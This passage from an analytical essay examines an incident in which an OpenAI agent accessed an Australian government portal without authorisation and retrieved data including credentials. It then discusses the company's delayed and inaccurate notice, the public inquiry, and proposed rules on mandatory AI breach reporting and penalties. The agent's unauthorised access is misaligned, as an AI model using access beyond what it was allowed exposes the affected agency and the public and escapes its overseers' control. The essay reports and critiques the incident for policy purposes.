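OpenAI's silence over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. It knew the portal had a weakness, and the agency apparently did not. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it, perhaps to look for something more sensitive than spending figures. If OpenAI had told the agency in August, the agency could have taken the portal offline. Under the argument above, OpenAI had a duty to give prompt notice even if the agent did no lasting damage, because only OpenAI knew what others needed to know to protect themselves.

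The notice was also poor when it came. The Insider reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said an incident report must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. The company had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Yet the later public statement, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this only after it sent the email, in which case it needed to correct the email quickly. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September still said there was no evidence of access to credentials, and described the incident as low in impact.

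The government caused some of the delay. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the call to the Prime Minister's office, although the agency needed part of that time to check that the report was true. To get prompt notice, a government needs a reporting address that staff monitor at weekends.

OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitted both the unauthorised access and the poor response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated this at the inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes the lesson he drew, that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify those affected immediately and keep them updated, and that it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. He also accepted that the hacks should not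 have happened, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

This partly met the duty of accountability, because the company explained itself to people entitled to ask, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A witness from Anthropic, a rival developer, told the inquiry that his company had found no such access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner", but it had found nothing that would test that commitment.

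OpenAI's duty to notify seems to have been only a moral one. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged that notice was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that developers of the most advanced models would have to keep security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, though the government had not yet said how rapidly.

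The starting point of a reporting deadline may matter more than its length. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. Under a similar rule, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by day 57 instead of day 83, still nearly two months after the event. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for problems. The law should therefore require companies to monitor as well as notify, and penalise them for missing what a reasonable check would have found.

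Penalties can discourage reporting too. A government review of the incident recommended considering a new crime of "failure to prevent", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian account of BBC reporting. The crime would apply to a company whose AI model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent, which is close to careless deployment as defined earlier. A company that might be guilty of it would hesitate to send the government a full account of what its agent did. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a compromise that a parliamentary committee proposed in its final report. Regulators could not use a company's mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and punish any wrongdoing they found.
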